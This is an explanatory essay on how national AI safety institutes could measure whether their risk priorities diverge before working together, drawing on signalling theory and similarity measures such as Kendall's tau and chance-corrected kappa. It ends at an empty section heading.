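# Measuring whether national AI safety institutes share the same risk priorities before they work together

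## National AI safety institutes and their joint work

National AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI systems and study the harm those systems could do. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. All of these bodies are commonly called institutes, although the American one is officially a center and the European Union's is an office. Nine countries and the EU coordinate this work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its members sign joint statements and run tests together. A signed statement does not establish whether members would put the same risks first, so an institute has reason to ask about this before it lends staff and money to a joint project.

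In February 2026 the members published eight points of consensus on evaluation, the testing of what AI models can do and how they behave. The list appears in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (UK AISI is the British institute, now officially the AI Security Institute). Evaluators, the members agreed, should:

- set a clear objective before they test
- describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work
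- match the test conditions to the purpose of the test
- check the quality of their results, even when resources are short
- report each evaluation separately
- write headline findings that non-specialists can follow
- make results robust, for example by giving estimates of uncertainty
- consider how models perform in different languages and cultures

All eight consensus areas concern how to run or report a test, and none specifies a danger to test for first. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), an announcement by the US standards agency NIST, describes the consensus as preliminary and relating to automated evaluations, in which software grades the model's answers.

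The members also listed open questions. One was which measurements evaluators should take first, including in capability elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance), given limited money, people and time. This question did not cover which risks should come first, such as whether help with biological weapons should take priority over fraud. The other questions were whether evaluations should start from a theory of how the measured property could lead to real harm, how much to disclose about sensitive methods, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems as opposed to the models inside them.

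Five months later the French institute, INESIA, proposed a way to set priorities. According to the summary in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), evaluators should first establish what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. They should then begin with light tests that show whether deeper work is worthwhile. This advice is sensible, but two institutes could follow it and still choose different priorities, because a regulator deciding whether a company has broken the law needs different results from a unit that briefs ministers on national security.

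### The Network and its members

The Network grew out of the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where ten countries and the EU endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). They declared their intention to work together to "define priorities", among other aims, but did not yet define any. Germany and Italy signed the statement but take part in the Network only through the EU (Adan, Guest and Araujo, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). By September, the US government had confirmed Kenya as the last of the initial members, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

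The ten initial members, who met in San Francisco that November, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership was the same in July 2026. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) lists four priority areas: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. These are kinds of activity, not risks, so an institute could work in all four while studying only cyberattacks or only deepfakes. Each of the four descriptions also includes the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", which lets each member decide how far to go.

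The United States was the first chair. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members adopted the new name and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. They met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice guide.

The members are different kinds of organisation. Several are research bodies. CSIS reported that South Korea's institute was inside a government-funded electronics laboratory and that Singapore's was at Nanyang Technological University. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, and in June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce told it to write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards. Japan's institute is part of a public agency that promotes information technology, Britain's is part of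 the science ministry, and Australia's is part of the industry ministry.

The EU AI Office enforces the EU AI Act. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by a Brussels think tank, described it as the only member institution with regulatory powers and the one with the broadest scope. INESIA is a coordinating office with four bodies under it. One is LNE, the French metrology laboratory, which lists the others as the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and a government centre of expertise on digital regulation (LNE, 2025). A defence and security secretariat and a directorate for enterprise jointly lead INESIA. Kenya had not said in 2024 whether it would set up an institute, and its Special Envoy for Technology, Philip Thigo, represented it at the network's launch, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI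 Safety Network in San Francisco*.

Where an institute is based probably affects its priorities. CFG observed that the EU AI Office and the Singaporean body had to balance safety against goals such as innovation and AI adoption. Members also join for national reasons, and some say so. NIST wrote that CAISI takes part to further practices that, among other things, "reflect American values", and the Australian institute's goals include shaping international governance "in Australia's interests". None of this proves that the members rank risks differently, but it gives a prospective partner reason to check.

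### Stated and revealed priorities

A priority is the weight a body gives one risk against others when staff, money or attention is limited. The definition depends on this limit, because without it a body could study every risk at once and would never have to show which it thought most pressing. A body's stated priority is the risk it says comes first, while its revealed priority is the risk it puts first in its spending, outputs and decisions.

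By the Network's launch, its members had drawn up a joint research agenda on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated images, sound and text, whose risks range from impersonation and fraud to child sexual abuse material. NIST's fact sheet for the event, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, announced more than $11 million in support but listed only three governments as funders. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years, Australia promised 2.2 million Australian dollars a year, and the United States promised $3.8 million, which was also to pay for wider work on responsible AI in developing countries. Private funders supplied the rest. The pledges show a difference in funding that the joint agenda does not, but they may exaggerate how far the members' priorities differed. The other seven members did not necessarily care less about synthetic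 content, since some had barely begun to hire, and a pledge depends on the budget calendar as well as on what a government fears.

Apparent agreement is agreement on words or lists that does not extend to choices. Suppose two institutes both list cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud as serious risks. The first assigns eight of its ten testers to biological weapons, and the second assigns eight of its ten to fraud. Their diplomats could easily draft a joint declaration, but a joint project on biological weapons would be central to the first institute's work and minor for the second.

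### What joint work requires

Joint work may require institutes to share methods, priorities or decision thresholds, and they can share any one of these without the other two.

The Network (NAAIMES) has made the most progress on methods. In July, its members completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide that covers the process from choosing a public benchmark (a ready-made set of test questions) to debugging. The guide calls for the same scoring criteria and graders for every model under comparison, but it allows prompts to differ between models if the aim is to find the best that each can do.

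The guide leaves that aim to the evaluator. Its examples of a legitimate purpose include comparing the capabilities of several models and assessing the risk that one model will assist cyberattacks. Its scope is deliberately limited, mostly to capability tests. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of how far a model helps people do things they otherwise could not, or the interpretation of results. Two institutes could therefore follow the guide exactly, study different dangers, and draw opposite conclusions from the same score.

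A decision threshold is the level of evidence or harm at which a body acts. Whether institutes should share thresholds is disputed. CSIS compared common definitions to a measuring stick, with governments agreeing on the scale and each choosing its own point on it according to the risk it tolerates, as happens with cars and aircraft. Adan and colleagues argued that the acceptable level of risk is more a normative question than an empirical one and that the Network should not address it. According to CFG, countries and companies had agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risks by the Paris summit of February 2025. A guide that doesn't cover how to interpret results cannot supply those thresholds. Adan and colleagues are probably right that a technical forum is a poor place to decide how much danger a society should accept, but an institute that relies on a partner's all-clear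 still needs to know what results that partner would have considered alarming.

How much the institutes must agree on depends on the project. Two institutes that exchange testing software need compatible methods and little else. To test a hazard jointly, both must rank it high enough to keep staff on it until the test is finished. Mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts another's findings instead of repeating the work, requires the most agreement, because a finding such as "no serious concern" depends on the threshold used by the authority that made it.

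Different priorities can be useful. CSIS suggested that the Network might draw on each member's comparative advantage in expertise, capacity and funding. If members divided the work this way, an institute most concerned with biological weapons could work well with one most concerned with fraud, as long as each knows the other's priorities and someone covers the risks that neither ranks highly.

Partners that discover late that their risk priorities differ can waste limited staff time. In 2024 CSIS put the typical member's budget at around $10 million a year, compared with about £50 million for Britain, and the staff of the more established institutes at 20 to 30. A project that occupies four people takes about a sixth of a staff of 25. If one partner regards the hazard as marginal, its share of that labour may go into a test that nobody in its government uses. Asking beforehand which results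 would change the next step, as INESIA advises, guards against this.

Partners may also interpret the same test result differently. Suppose a model completes 10% of the tasks in a test of hacking skill. One institute had expected zero and calls for new safeguards. The other had worried about a score above 50% and finds the result reassuring, so the developer receives two conflicting official assessments. NAAIMES recommends a human baseline, which helps show whether a score of 10% is strong or poor but cannot determine how much hacking skill is too much.

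A partner may also withdraw halfway if its ministry asks why its testers are working on another country's main worry. Little in the Network's design would prevent this. Adan and colleagues described it in 2024 as more a gathering of separate entities than an entity itself, with no formal decision-making procedures. These problems are inferences from how joint work runs, not a count of failed projects.

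### Older experience with shared rules

The institutes have worked together as a group only since 2024, too short a time to show whether common methods lead to common choices. Authorities in other fields have far longer experience of harmonisation, which means adopting common rules or guidelines in different countries.

Regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States founded the International Council for Harmonisation in 1990 to end the need to repeat trials and paperwork for each market. Its guidelines cover how to test a drug's quality, safety and efficacy, and companies now submit applications to the agencies in a largely common format. Each agency still decides for itself whether a drug's benefits outweigh its harms.

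Central bank governors set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974. It writes standards for bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors do. Its 1988 accord required capital of at least 8% of a bank's assets, with risky loans counted more heavily than safe ones. Later versions let large banks estimate some of those risks with their own models if a supervisor approved. The Committee cannot force its members to adopt the standards, which take effect through national law.

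In accounting, the International Accounting Standards Board has issued the International Financial Reporting Standards since 2001. The EU has required them for the group accounts of listed companies since 2005, and well over a hundred jurisdictions now have similar requirements, although American companies follow US rules. The standards leave room for judgement, for instance about when an asset has lost value, and national authorities check how companies exercise that judgement.

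These fields are informative because separate authorities apply shared rules to similar, sometimes identical, material and record their decisions. When two agencies with the same guidelines receive the same trial data on a drug and only one approves it, something other than the written guidelines or the data must explain the difference.

The comparison with AI is weak in several ways. A medicines agency can keep a drug off the market and a bank supervisor can order a bank to hold more capital, but most AI institutes can only test, publish and advise. Legal decisions produce dated documents that give reasons, whereas an institute may leave no record of deciding not to study a risk. The older fields also have mature measures, such as survival in a clinical trial or a capital ratio. AI benchmarks become outdated quickly, and NAAIMES warns evaluators about "saturated" benchmarks, on which all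 the leading models score too high for the results to distinguish them.

The institutes can learn more from disagreement in the older fields than from agreement. If medicines agencies still disagree after decades of common guidelines, a first guide to best practice is unlikely to align the institutes' choices by itself. When the agencies do agree, it may be because they have legal duties and settled measures that most institutes lack.

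## What priority divergence is and how to calculate it

Priority divergence means that the weights two institutes give to risks differ by more than the weights given by people within each institute. The definition accounts for internal disagreement because two institutes' official positions may be no further apart than the views of two colleagues in the same office. An institute considering a partnership needs to know the cause of a gap as well as its size, since the cause determines the remedy.

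### Why priorities differ

Institutes may weight risks differently because they estimate likelihood and harm differently, hold different values, have different legal mandates or have different capacities.

Two institutes can have different priorities because they estimate risks differently. Suppose they agree that an AI-assisted release of a pathogen would kill 10,000 people, but one puts the yearly chance at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 10,000. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year on the first estimate and one on the second, so the institutes would fund work on this risk very differently even if they cared equally about each death. They could narrow the gap by exchanging data or by jointly testing whatever their estimates depend on, such as whether a model helps a novice with laboratory work.

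Evidence cannot settle a difference in values. A certain loss of £500 million, spread over a million victims of fraud, has the same expected cost as a 1% chance of a £50 billion disaster. Two institutes could accept both figures and still disagree about which to prevent, because one gives extra weight to catastrophes and the other to harm that people are already suffering. They may also disagree about how much weight to give harm abroad. Instead of testing further, they can bargain, for example by each supporting one project that the other wants, or they can leave the disputed risk out of their joint work.

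Two institutes can have different priorities because their legal mandates differ, even if their officials agree about facts and values. The EU AI Office has to enforce a statute, while a research institute can drop a topic that no longer seems urgent. Persuading officials achieves little when they can't change their mandates. The partners should look for a project that falls within both mandates, or ask the ministries that wrote the mandates to change them.

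Of the causes of divergence, a lack of capacity is the easiest to mistake for a lack of concern. An institute may consider biological weapons the gravest risk but do nothing about them because it has no biologists or security-cleared staff. *Choice or Circumstance* (Häge, 2011) makes a similar point about military alliances. If Luxembourg and Bolivia cannot come to each other's aid, they are unlikely to sign a defence pact, whatever they think of each other. A partner can respond to a gap in capacity by lending staff or equipment, or by doing that part of the work itself.

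When institutes differ in mandate or capacity, it can make sense to divide the work. Suppose two institutes each want a biological test and a language test of the same two models. Institute A needs two weeks for each biological test and four for each language test, while Institute B needs eight and two. If each ran all four tests itself, they would spend 32 weeks in total. If A ran both biological tests and B ran both language tests, they would spend eight. This saving depends on each institute wanting and trusting the other's results. If their values differ so much that neither cares about the other's results, they can still test more together than either could alone, but they have little to exchange.

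An institute can look for the cause of a gap by asking whether its partner would change its weights if a particular test found no danger, if the law allowed it to, or if it had ten more specialists. A gap that would remain after all of these changes probably reflects different values. The answers will rarely point to a single cause, because the causes affect one another. For example, an institute without biologists may underestimate biological risk because nobody on its staff is looking for it.

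### Why statements are weak evidence

The simplest way to learn a partner's priorities is to ask, but the partner may have a reason to slant its answer. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that affect the sender and listener only through the listener's response. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, illustrated its limits with a job applicant who knows her own ability. If she would be unhappy in a job that did not suit her, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding, better-paid job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim that she can do it well.

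Institutes usually fall between these cases. Both partners want to catch dangerous models, but each would like the other's staff to work on the risk that worries it most. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed this kind of partial conflict. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, sets out the standard example. A sender knows a number t, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver does not know t and must choose an action y. The receiver's loss is (y − t)², so the receiver wants y to equal t. The sender's loss is (y − t − b)², so the sender wants y to equal t + b. Both sides know b, which measures the difference between their interests. For institutes, t could be the seriousness of a hazard and y the effort a partner devotes to it.

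Exact honesty cannot last in this game, because if the receiver believed every report, the sender would report t + b and get the action it wanted. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an adviser who favours military intervention and, without admitting it, describes the conflict as more serious than it is. A receiver who expects exaggeration will discount the report, which gives the sender a reason to exaggerate more.

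Vague messages can still be credible. If the sender can choose only between "low" and "high", the step up may be too large to be tempting. In equilibrium, therefore, the sender reveals only the range in which t lies. At the border between two ranges, the sender must be indifferent between the actions that the two messages would produce. From this condition Wolitzky derives an equation under which each range is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest range has length L, then N ranges fill the whole scale when

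NL + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

Since L must be greater than zero, N distinguishable messages are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. When b is 0.05, this expression equals 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the sender can convey at most three. These cover the ranges from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. The top message is the least precise because it covers more than half the scale. When b is 0.25, the expression equals 1 for two messages, so the sender has only one message, which conveys no information.

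The table gives the best possible result for several values of b. "Uncertainty removed" is how much the variance of t falls, on average, after the receiver hears the message.

| Difference of interests (b) | Maximum number of messages | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

Talk is therefore least informative when the institutes' interests diverge most. Institutes with nearly the same interests can learn almost everything by asking each other. The values of b apply only to this stylised example and do not correspond to points in a budget or a survey.

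People are somewhat more honest than the model implies. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports laboratory experiments in which senders conveyed less as their interests moved away from the receivers', as Sobel and Crawford had predicted, but their messages were still more informative than the theory allowed. Institutes that expect to work together for years have a further reason to be candid, since a partner may catch an exaggeration later. Their statements therefore provide some evidence, though it is weak.

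An institute may answer more honestly when asked which of two risks is worse than when asked how serious each one is. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants a customer to buy either one. The customer has no reason to believe general praise but can believe the seller about which good is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, an institute that wants its partner to do more about every risk has little reason to lie about which of two risks is worse. This no longer holds if the institute wants to steer its partner towards one of them. Wolitzky doubts that the seller's message would stay informative if the seller slightly preferred to sell one of the goods.

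Joint statements can also hide disagreement. Häge and Hug (2016), in *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations*, found that the UN General Assembly had adopted between about 50% and 90% of its resolutions without a vote, depending on the year. A state may let a resolution pass because of pressure from its peers, a stronger state's threats or promises, a trade of votes, or a wish to avoid looking like the loser. Häge and Hug nevertheless counted these decisions as votes in favour, partly because the same motives can affect a recorded vote. That is reasonable at the UN, where recorded votes also reveal disagreement, but a joint statement by the institutes, taken alone, shows only that no member objected strongly enough to block it.

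### Agreements with unstated reasons

Joint texts can be useful even if they reveal little about priorities. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) observed that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they cannot agree on an abstraction, they look for agreement on something more specific. Sunstein thought this helped keep society stable and let people with different beliefs show one another respect. Such agreements last partly because nobody has to defend the reasons behind them.

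A later essay, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007), distinguishes agreements on abstract formulas, such as freedom of speech, from agreements on particular practices. A shared list of AI risks resembles an agreement on a formula, since each institute can endorse "biological risk" and decide for itself how much work to do on it. A plan to run a specific test on a specific model is an agreement on a practice, and it gives a joint project a firmer basis.

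Suppose one institute is worried about terrorists and another about laboratory accidents. They could agree, without explaining their reasons, to test whether a model gives reliable instructions for growing a pathogen. But they might disagree about what to do after the test. If the model refused every malicious request but gave honest researchers careless safety advice, the first institute might see no need for further work while the second wanted to continue.

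Measuring priorities can therefore expose a dispute that was harmless while nobody mentioned it. For a single test, partners may need to agree only on the test and on what they will do with the result. A programme lasting several years justifies discussing priorities despite this risk, because the partners will have to choose topics that their original agreement did not cover.

### Calculating the gap

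Suppose two invented institutes each divide 100 points among five risks according to the importance they attach to each. (Surveys can produce figures of this kind.)

| Risk | Institute A | Institute B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 35 | 25 | 10 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Loss of control | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Fraud and data leakage | 12 | 38 | 26 |
| Failures across languages | 8 | 22 | 14 |

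The crudest measure is the overlap of their lists:

overlap = risks on both lists / risks on either list.

Both institutes list the same five risks, so the overlap is 5/5, or 100%. Shorter lists are more revealing. If each institute named only its top three risks, the two lists would cover five different risks and share only cyber misuse, so the overlap would be 1/5, or 20%.

Kendall's tau compares rankings. It takes every pair of risks and checks whether the two institutes put them in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order, D pairs are in opposite orders and there are n risks with no ties, then

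tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Five risks make ten pairs. A and B agree on the order of five pairs (both rank cyber misuse above loss of control, for example) and disagree on the other five, such as whether biological weapons rank above fraud. Tau is therefore (5 − 5)/10, or 0, which means that knowing which of two risks A ranks higher doesn't help you guess which one B ranks higher.

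Tau ignores the size of the differences, which matters when an institute has to assign staff. A better measure for that purpose is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two allocations:

gap = ½ Σ |a − b|,

where a and b are the points that the institutes give to the same risk. The differences between A and B add up to 80, so the gap is 40. Halving the sum avoids counting each moved point twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. To match B, A would have to take 40 of its 100 points from cyber misuse, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, and give them to fraud and language failures.

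The two measures can give opposite results. Allocations of 22, 21, 20, 19, 18 and 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 have reversed rankings and a tau of −1, but moving just six points would make them match. Allocations of 80, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 24, 22, 20, 18, 16 have identical rankings and a tau of 1, but the gap between them is 56 points. The gap in points is usually more useful for decisions about joint work, although tau is safer when respondents can rank risks but would only be guessing at exact weights.

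Both measures depend on how the analyst groups the risks. If A and B had put cyber misuse, biological and chemical weapons, and fraud and data leakage in one category, A would have given it 72 points and B 73. The gap would have fallen from 40 points to 15, even though neither institute's priorities had changed. Partners should therefore agree on the categories before they see any figures, and keep risks that need different staff separate.

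For more than two bodies, Kendall's W summarises how closely the rankings agree. The analyst adds up the ranks that all m bodies give to each risk, calls each total R, and compares the totals with their mean:

W = 12 Σ (R − mean of R)² / (m²(n³ − n)).

W is 1 if every body produces the same ranking and 0 if all the rank totals are equal. If m bodies rank at random, W averages 1/m. For A and B, W is 0.45, which is not evidence of moderate agreement because two random rankings would average 0.5.

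Suppose that ten institutes answer, five exactly like A and five exactly like B. W is again 0.45, now far above the random average of 0.1. The institutes agree more than chance would produce because each shares its ranking with four others, but W alone does not show that they are split into two camps. An analyst should therefore report W together with the gap for each of the 45 pairs.

### Agreement by chance

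Political scientists have argued for decades about how to measure the similarity of states' foreign policies. Their usual data are alliances, on the assumption that states with similar interests choose similar allies. Häge traces the argument from Bueno de Mesquita, who proposed a version of Kendall's tau in 1975. In 1999 Signorino and Ritter objected that tau shows whether two states rank their ties in a similar order, not whether they have the same ties. They proposed a measure called S, which Häge gives in simplified form as

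S = 1 − 2 × (sum of differences / largest possible sum of differences).

S runs from −1 to 1 and became the standard measure, but some of its results were implausible. Britain's interests throughout the Cold War came out considerably closer to China's than to those of the United States. Most pairs of states have no alliance, and S counts it as agreement when two states both lack an alliance with a third. Britain and China therefore looked similar because there were a great many countries with which neither had a pact.

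Häge proposed measures that correct for agreement by chance. They take the form

corrected agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Häge's worked figures also apply to lists of AI risks. Suppose two institutes each test for four of 20 possible risks, with none in common. They differ on eight risks, or 40%, so S is 0.2, a mildly positive score even though their lists don't overlap. Two institutes that each chose a fifth of the risks at random would differ on 32% of them on average, so the score corrected for chance is 1 − 0.40/0.32, or −0.25.

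The right correction depends on how much effort a choice takes. Häge recommended two measures, Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi, and only kappa allows for one body making more choices than the other. If a large institute tests for 14 of the 20 risks and a small one tests for six of those same 14, they again differ on eight and S is again 0.2. Kappa is 0.31, because the small institute could not have matched its partner more closely with only six tests. Pi is 0.2. Häge considered pi more suitable for acts that take little effort, such as UN votes, where a difference in how often states vote yes probably reflects a real difference of opinion. By the same reasoning, kappa suits testing programmes, which need staff, and pi suits lists in joint declarations, which take almost no effort to lengthen.

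The same problem affects the 100-point example. S for A and B is 0.68, which suggests strong similarity. The formula allows for a difference of 100 points on each of five risks, or 500 in total, but two allocations that each add up to 100 can differ by at most 200, so S cannot fall below 0.2 however much the institutes disagree. Kappa, calculated with squared differences as Häge prefers, is −0.25. Shuffling B's five figures at random among the risks gives a more intuitive version of the same check. The gap from A would then average about 31 points, which is less than the actual gap of 40.

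Weighting is another way to make S more plausible. *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* (2026), a blog post by the developer of software for these calculations, reworks Signorino and Ritter's example of Germany and Russia in 1914. The two had opposing alliances, but neither had a pact with 13 of the 20 European states in the data, and S is 0.40. When each state counts in proportion to its military and economic strength, S falls to −0.46. Häge accepted that weighting can give more sensible scores but considered it a second-best solution, because a few great powers then largely determine the result. A stronger objection applies to AI institutes, because weighting each risk by its importance would require someone to decide how important it is, which the institutes may disagree about.

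The blog post also questions the alliance data. Only about 35% of the alliances in one large dataset include a promise of mutual defence, while 56% include a promise not to attack, which states often make because they distrust each other. The post concludes that researchers use alliances mainly because data on them exist. An analyst who counted memoranda between AI institutes would risk the same mistake. Researchers are still debating the measures, too. *Concept and measurement* (Lee, 2024) re-examined tau and S and proposed alternatives, and *Downloadable Dyadic Foreign Policy Similarity Data Sets* includes a chance-corrected measure related to S that Benati and Capurri published in 2026.

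### Disagreement inside each institute

A gap larger than chance is still not enough to establish priority divergence. The 40-point gap compares two averages, which may conceal wide disagreement among the people behind them. Suppose that two officials in each institute had divided the points separately:

| Risk | A, official 1 | A, official 2 | B, official 1 | B, official 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
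| Cyber misuse | 50 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 30 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Loss of control | 10 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Fraud and data leakage | 6 | 18 | 25 | 51 |
| Failures across languages | 4 | 12 | 15 | 29 |

These figures produce the same averages as before. The two officials at A are 40 points apart, as are the two at B. The four possible pairings of an official from A with one from B have gaps of 30, 70, 30 and 50 points, an average of 45. The average gap between the institutes is therefore only five points larger than the gap within each. B's first official is closer to both officials at A than to the colleague at B. A partner that negotiated with this official would get a misleading impression of B, and a change of staff could reverse B's position.

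If the two officials in each institute had instead been only ten points apart, with the same averages, each official would have differed from both officials in the other institute by at least 30 points. The gap would then clearly reflect a difference between the institutes rather than which officials happened to answer.

The general calculation is

excess gap = average gap between the institutes − the larger of the two average gaps inside them,

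where each average covers pairs of individuals. Comparing individuals with individuals matters, because averaging removes personal differences and would make the gap between institutes look smaller than it is. In the table the excess is 45 − 40, or 5 points. In the version with close colleagues it is at least 30.

Two people per institute are too few for a firm conclusion. With ten from each, an analyst could pool all 20 allocations, split them at random into two groups of ten, and calculate the gap between the groups' averages, repeating this several thousand times. If the random groups often differed by as much as the real institutes, the evidence would not support a claim of divergence. If they almost never did, chance differences in who answered would be an unlikely explanation for the institutes' gap. An analyst cannot run this check if either institute can supply only one official answer.

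## What the institutes publish and what they do

A prospective partner can start comparing priorities using public information. Most institutes publish a mandate or research agenda that states their priorities. Their governments also announce budgets, partnerships and test results, which are evidence of what the institutes prioritize in practice.

### Stated priorities

The institutes do not describe their work in a common format, so the comparison has to draw on several kinds of document.

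When Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, ministers said it would study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. They said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The research agenda it published that May also covered loss of control (AI systems acting against their operators' intentions), AI's influence on people, and society's resilience.

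Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, told CAISI in June 2025 to focus on "demonstrable risks" and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also told it to look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in AI from adversary countries. NIST still cited Lutnick's direction in February 2026.

The EU's clearest list of risks is in the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies may sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks to health, safety, rights and society.

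The remaining documents are less specific. Singapore's government backed the Singapore Consensus of May 2025, in which researchers from several countries set out priorities for technical work. Japan's institute updated its guide to evaluating AI safety in March 2025. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives its institute a legal basis. France announced INESIA's tasks when it created the body in January 2025. The most recent text for Canada is the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

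| Institute | Risks named | What comes first | What is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons; crime; loss of control; influence on people; harm to society | Risks with security implications | Bias and freedom of speech |
| US | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; hidden behaviour in adversaries' AI | "Demonstrable" risks | Nothing stated |
| EU | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; manipulation | These four, for every signatory with a highly capable model | AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes |
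| Singapore | Many, arranged by type of research | No order | Nothing stated |
| Japan | Toxic output; misinformation and manipulation; unfairness; high-risk uses; loss of privacy; poor security | No order | Nothing stated |
| South Korea | Harm to life, bodily safety and property; loss of trust in AI | No order | Nothing stated |
| Canada | AI-related cyber risk; "frontier AI risks" in general | No order | Nothing stated |
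| France | Systemic risks to national security; unreliable models | No order | Nothing stated |

Five of the eight institutes don't rank their risks, and none gives weights, so an analyst cannot calculate Kendall's tau or a gap in points from these documents. The analyst can calculate only the overlap between lists, and only for the three institutes with specific lists. If manipulation counts as influence on people, and all weapons count as one risk, the British and EU lists share four risks out of six, or 67%. The American list shares two out of five with the EU's (40%) and two out of seven with Britain's (29%).

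The low overlap figure for Britain and the United States is misleading. Two of the three risks on the American list are also on the British one, and the figure is low mainly because Britain's list is longer. CAISI would probably find a British partner for most of what it wants to test, while the British institute would find an American partner for only part of its agenda.

The exclusions are more informative than the overlaps, since a body gives something up when it rules a subject out. Japan's guide covers fairness, which is close to the subject that British ministers excluded, so a joint project on biased models would suit Japan but be hard for Britain to justify. The EU's exclusion comes from the AI Act, which does not cover AI used only for national security, whereas France includes national security among INESIA's main tasks. French officials could therefore work with Britain on a military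 hazard that they could not take to the EU AI Office.

### The changes of name

In 2025, the British institute, the American institute and the Network all dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The Network followed in December, as MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*.

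Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) says that Britain turned sharply away from AI safety to align itself with new American priorities. Both countries refused to sign the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, and the article concludes that the British and American institutes now focus only on security risks.

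Britain's published work does not support the last part of that conclusion. After the renaming, the AI Security Institute studied whether chatbots misinform voters (September 2025), how AI persuades people (December 2025) and why models flatter their users (April 2026). In February 2026 it announced funding for 60 projects on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The institute was also working on security before the renaming. In May 2024, nine months earlier, it reported tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. The innocent explanation, that the new name described existing work, therefore accounts for much of the British case.

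Britain's agenda did change on criminal misuse. Invezz's *Lockstep with US?* (2025) reported that the renamed institute would have a criminal misuse team working with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute later published posts on future crimes (mid-2025), AI-generated child sexual abuse material (December 2025) and fraud (early 2026). A new team is better evidence of a priority than a new name, because it takes staff from other work.

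The suspicious reading has more support in the American case. OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus* described the US institute of 2024 as concentrating on detecting, tracking and watermarking AI-generated content. Its stated aims then included preventing risks to individual rights. Neither subject was among the risks Lutnick named a year later. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general framework for managing AI risk. Even so, "standards" accurately describes what NIST produces, and CAISI still tests models for dangerous capabilities. Its stated priorities now cover fewer social harms and put more emphasis on foreign competition. NIST wrote in 2026 that CAISI's work in the Network aims to promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence", and that it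 will continue to advocate for US interests.

The Network may have changed its name for practical reasons. Its American and British members had both dropped "safety" from their names, while the institutes in Canada, Japan and Australia had kept it, and the Network needed a name that suited them all. "Measurement, evaluation and science" also describes the February 2026 consensus well, since that was entirely about methods. A more suspicious explanation is that, under the new name, members no longer have to say in public what the measuring is for. The change probably matters little to a prospective partner, because even the 2024 mission statement did not rank risks.

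An institute can easily change its name, and the name is often aimed at a domestic audience. An analyst who wants to know whether the institute's priorities also changed should look for subjects it has dropped or new ones it has assigned staff to.

### Budgets and staff

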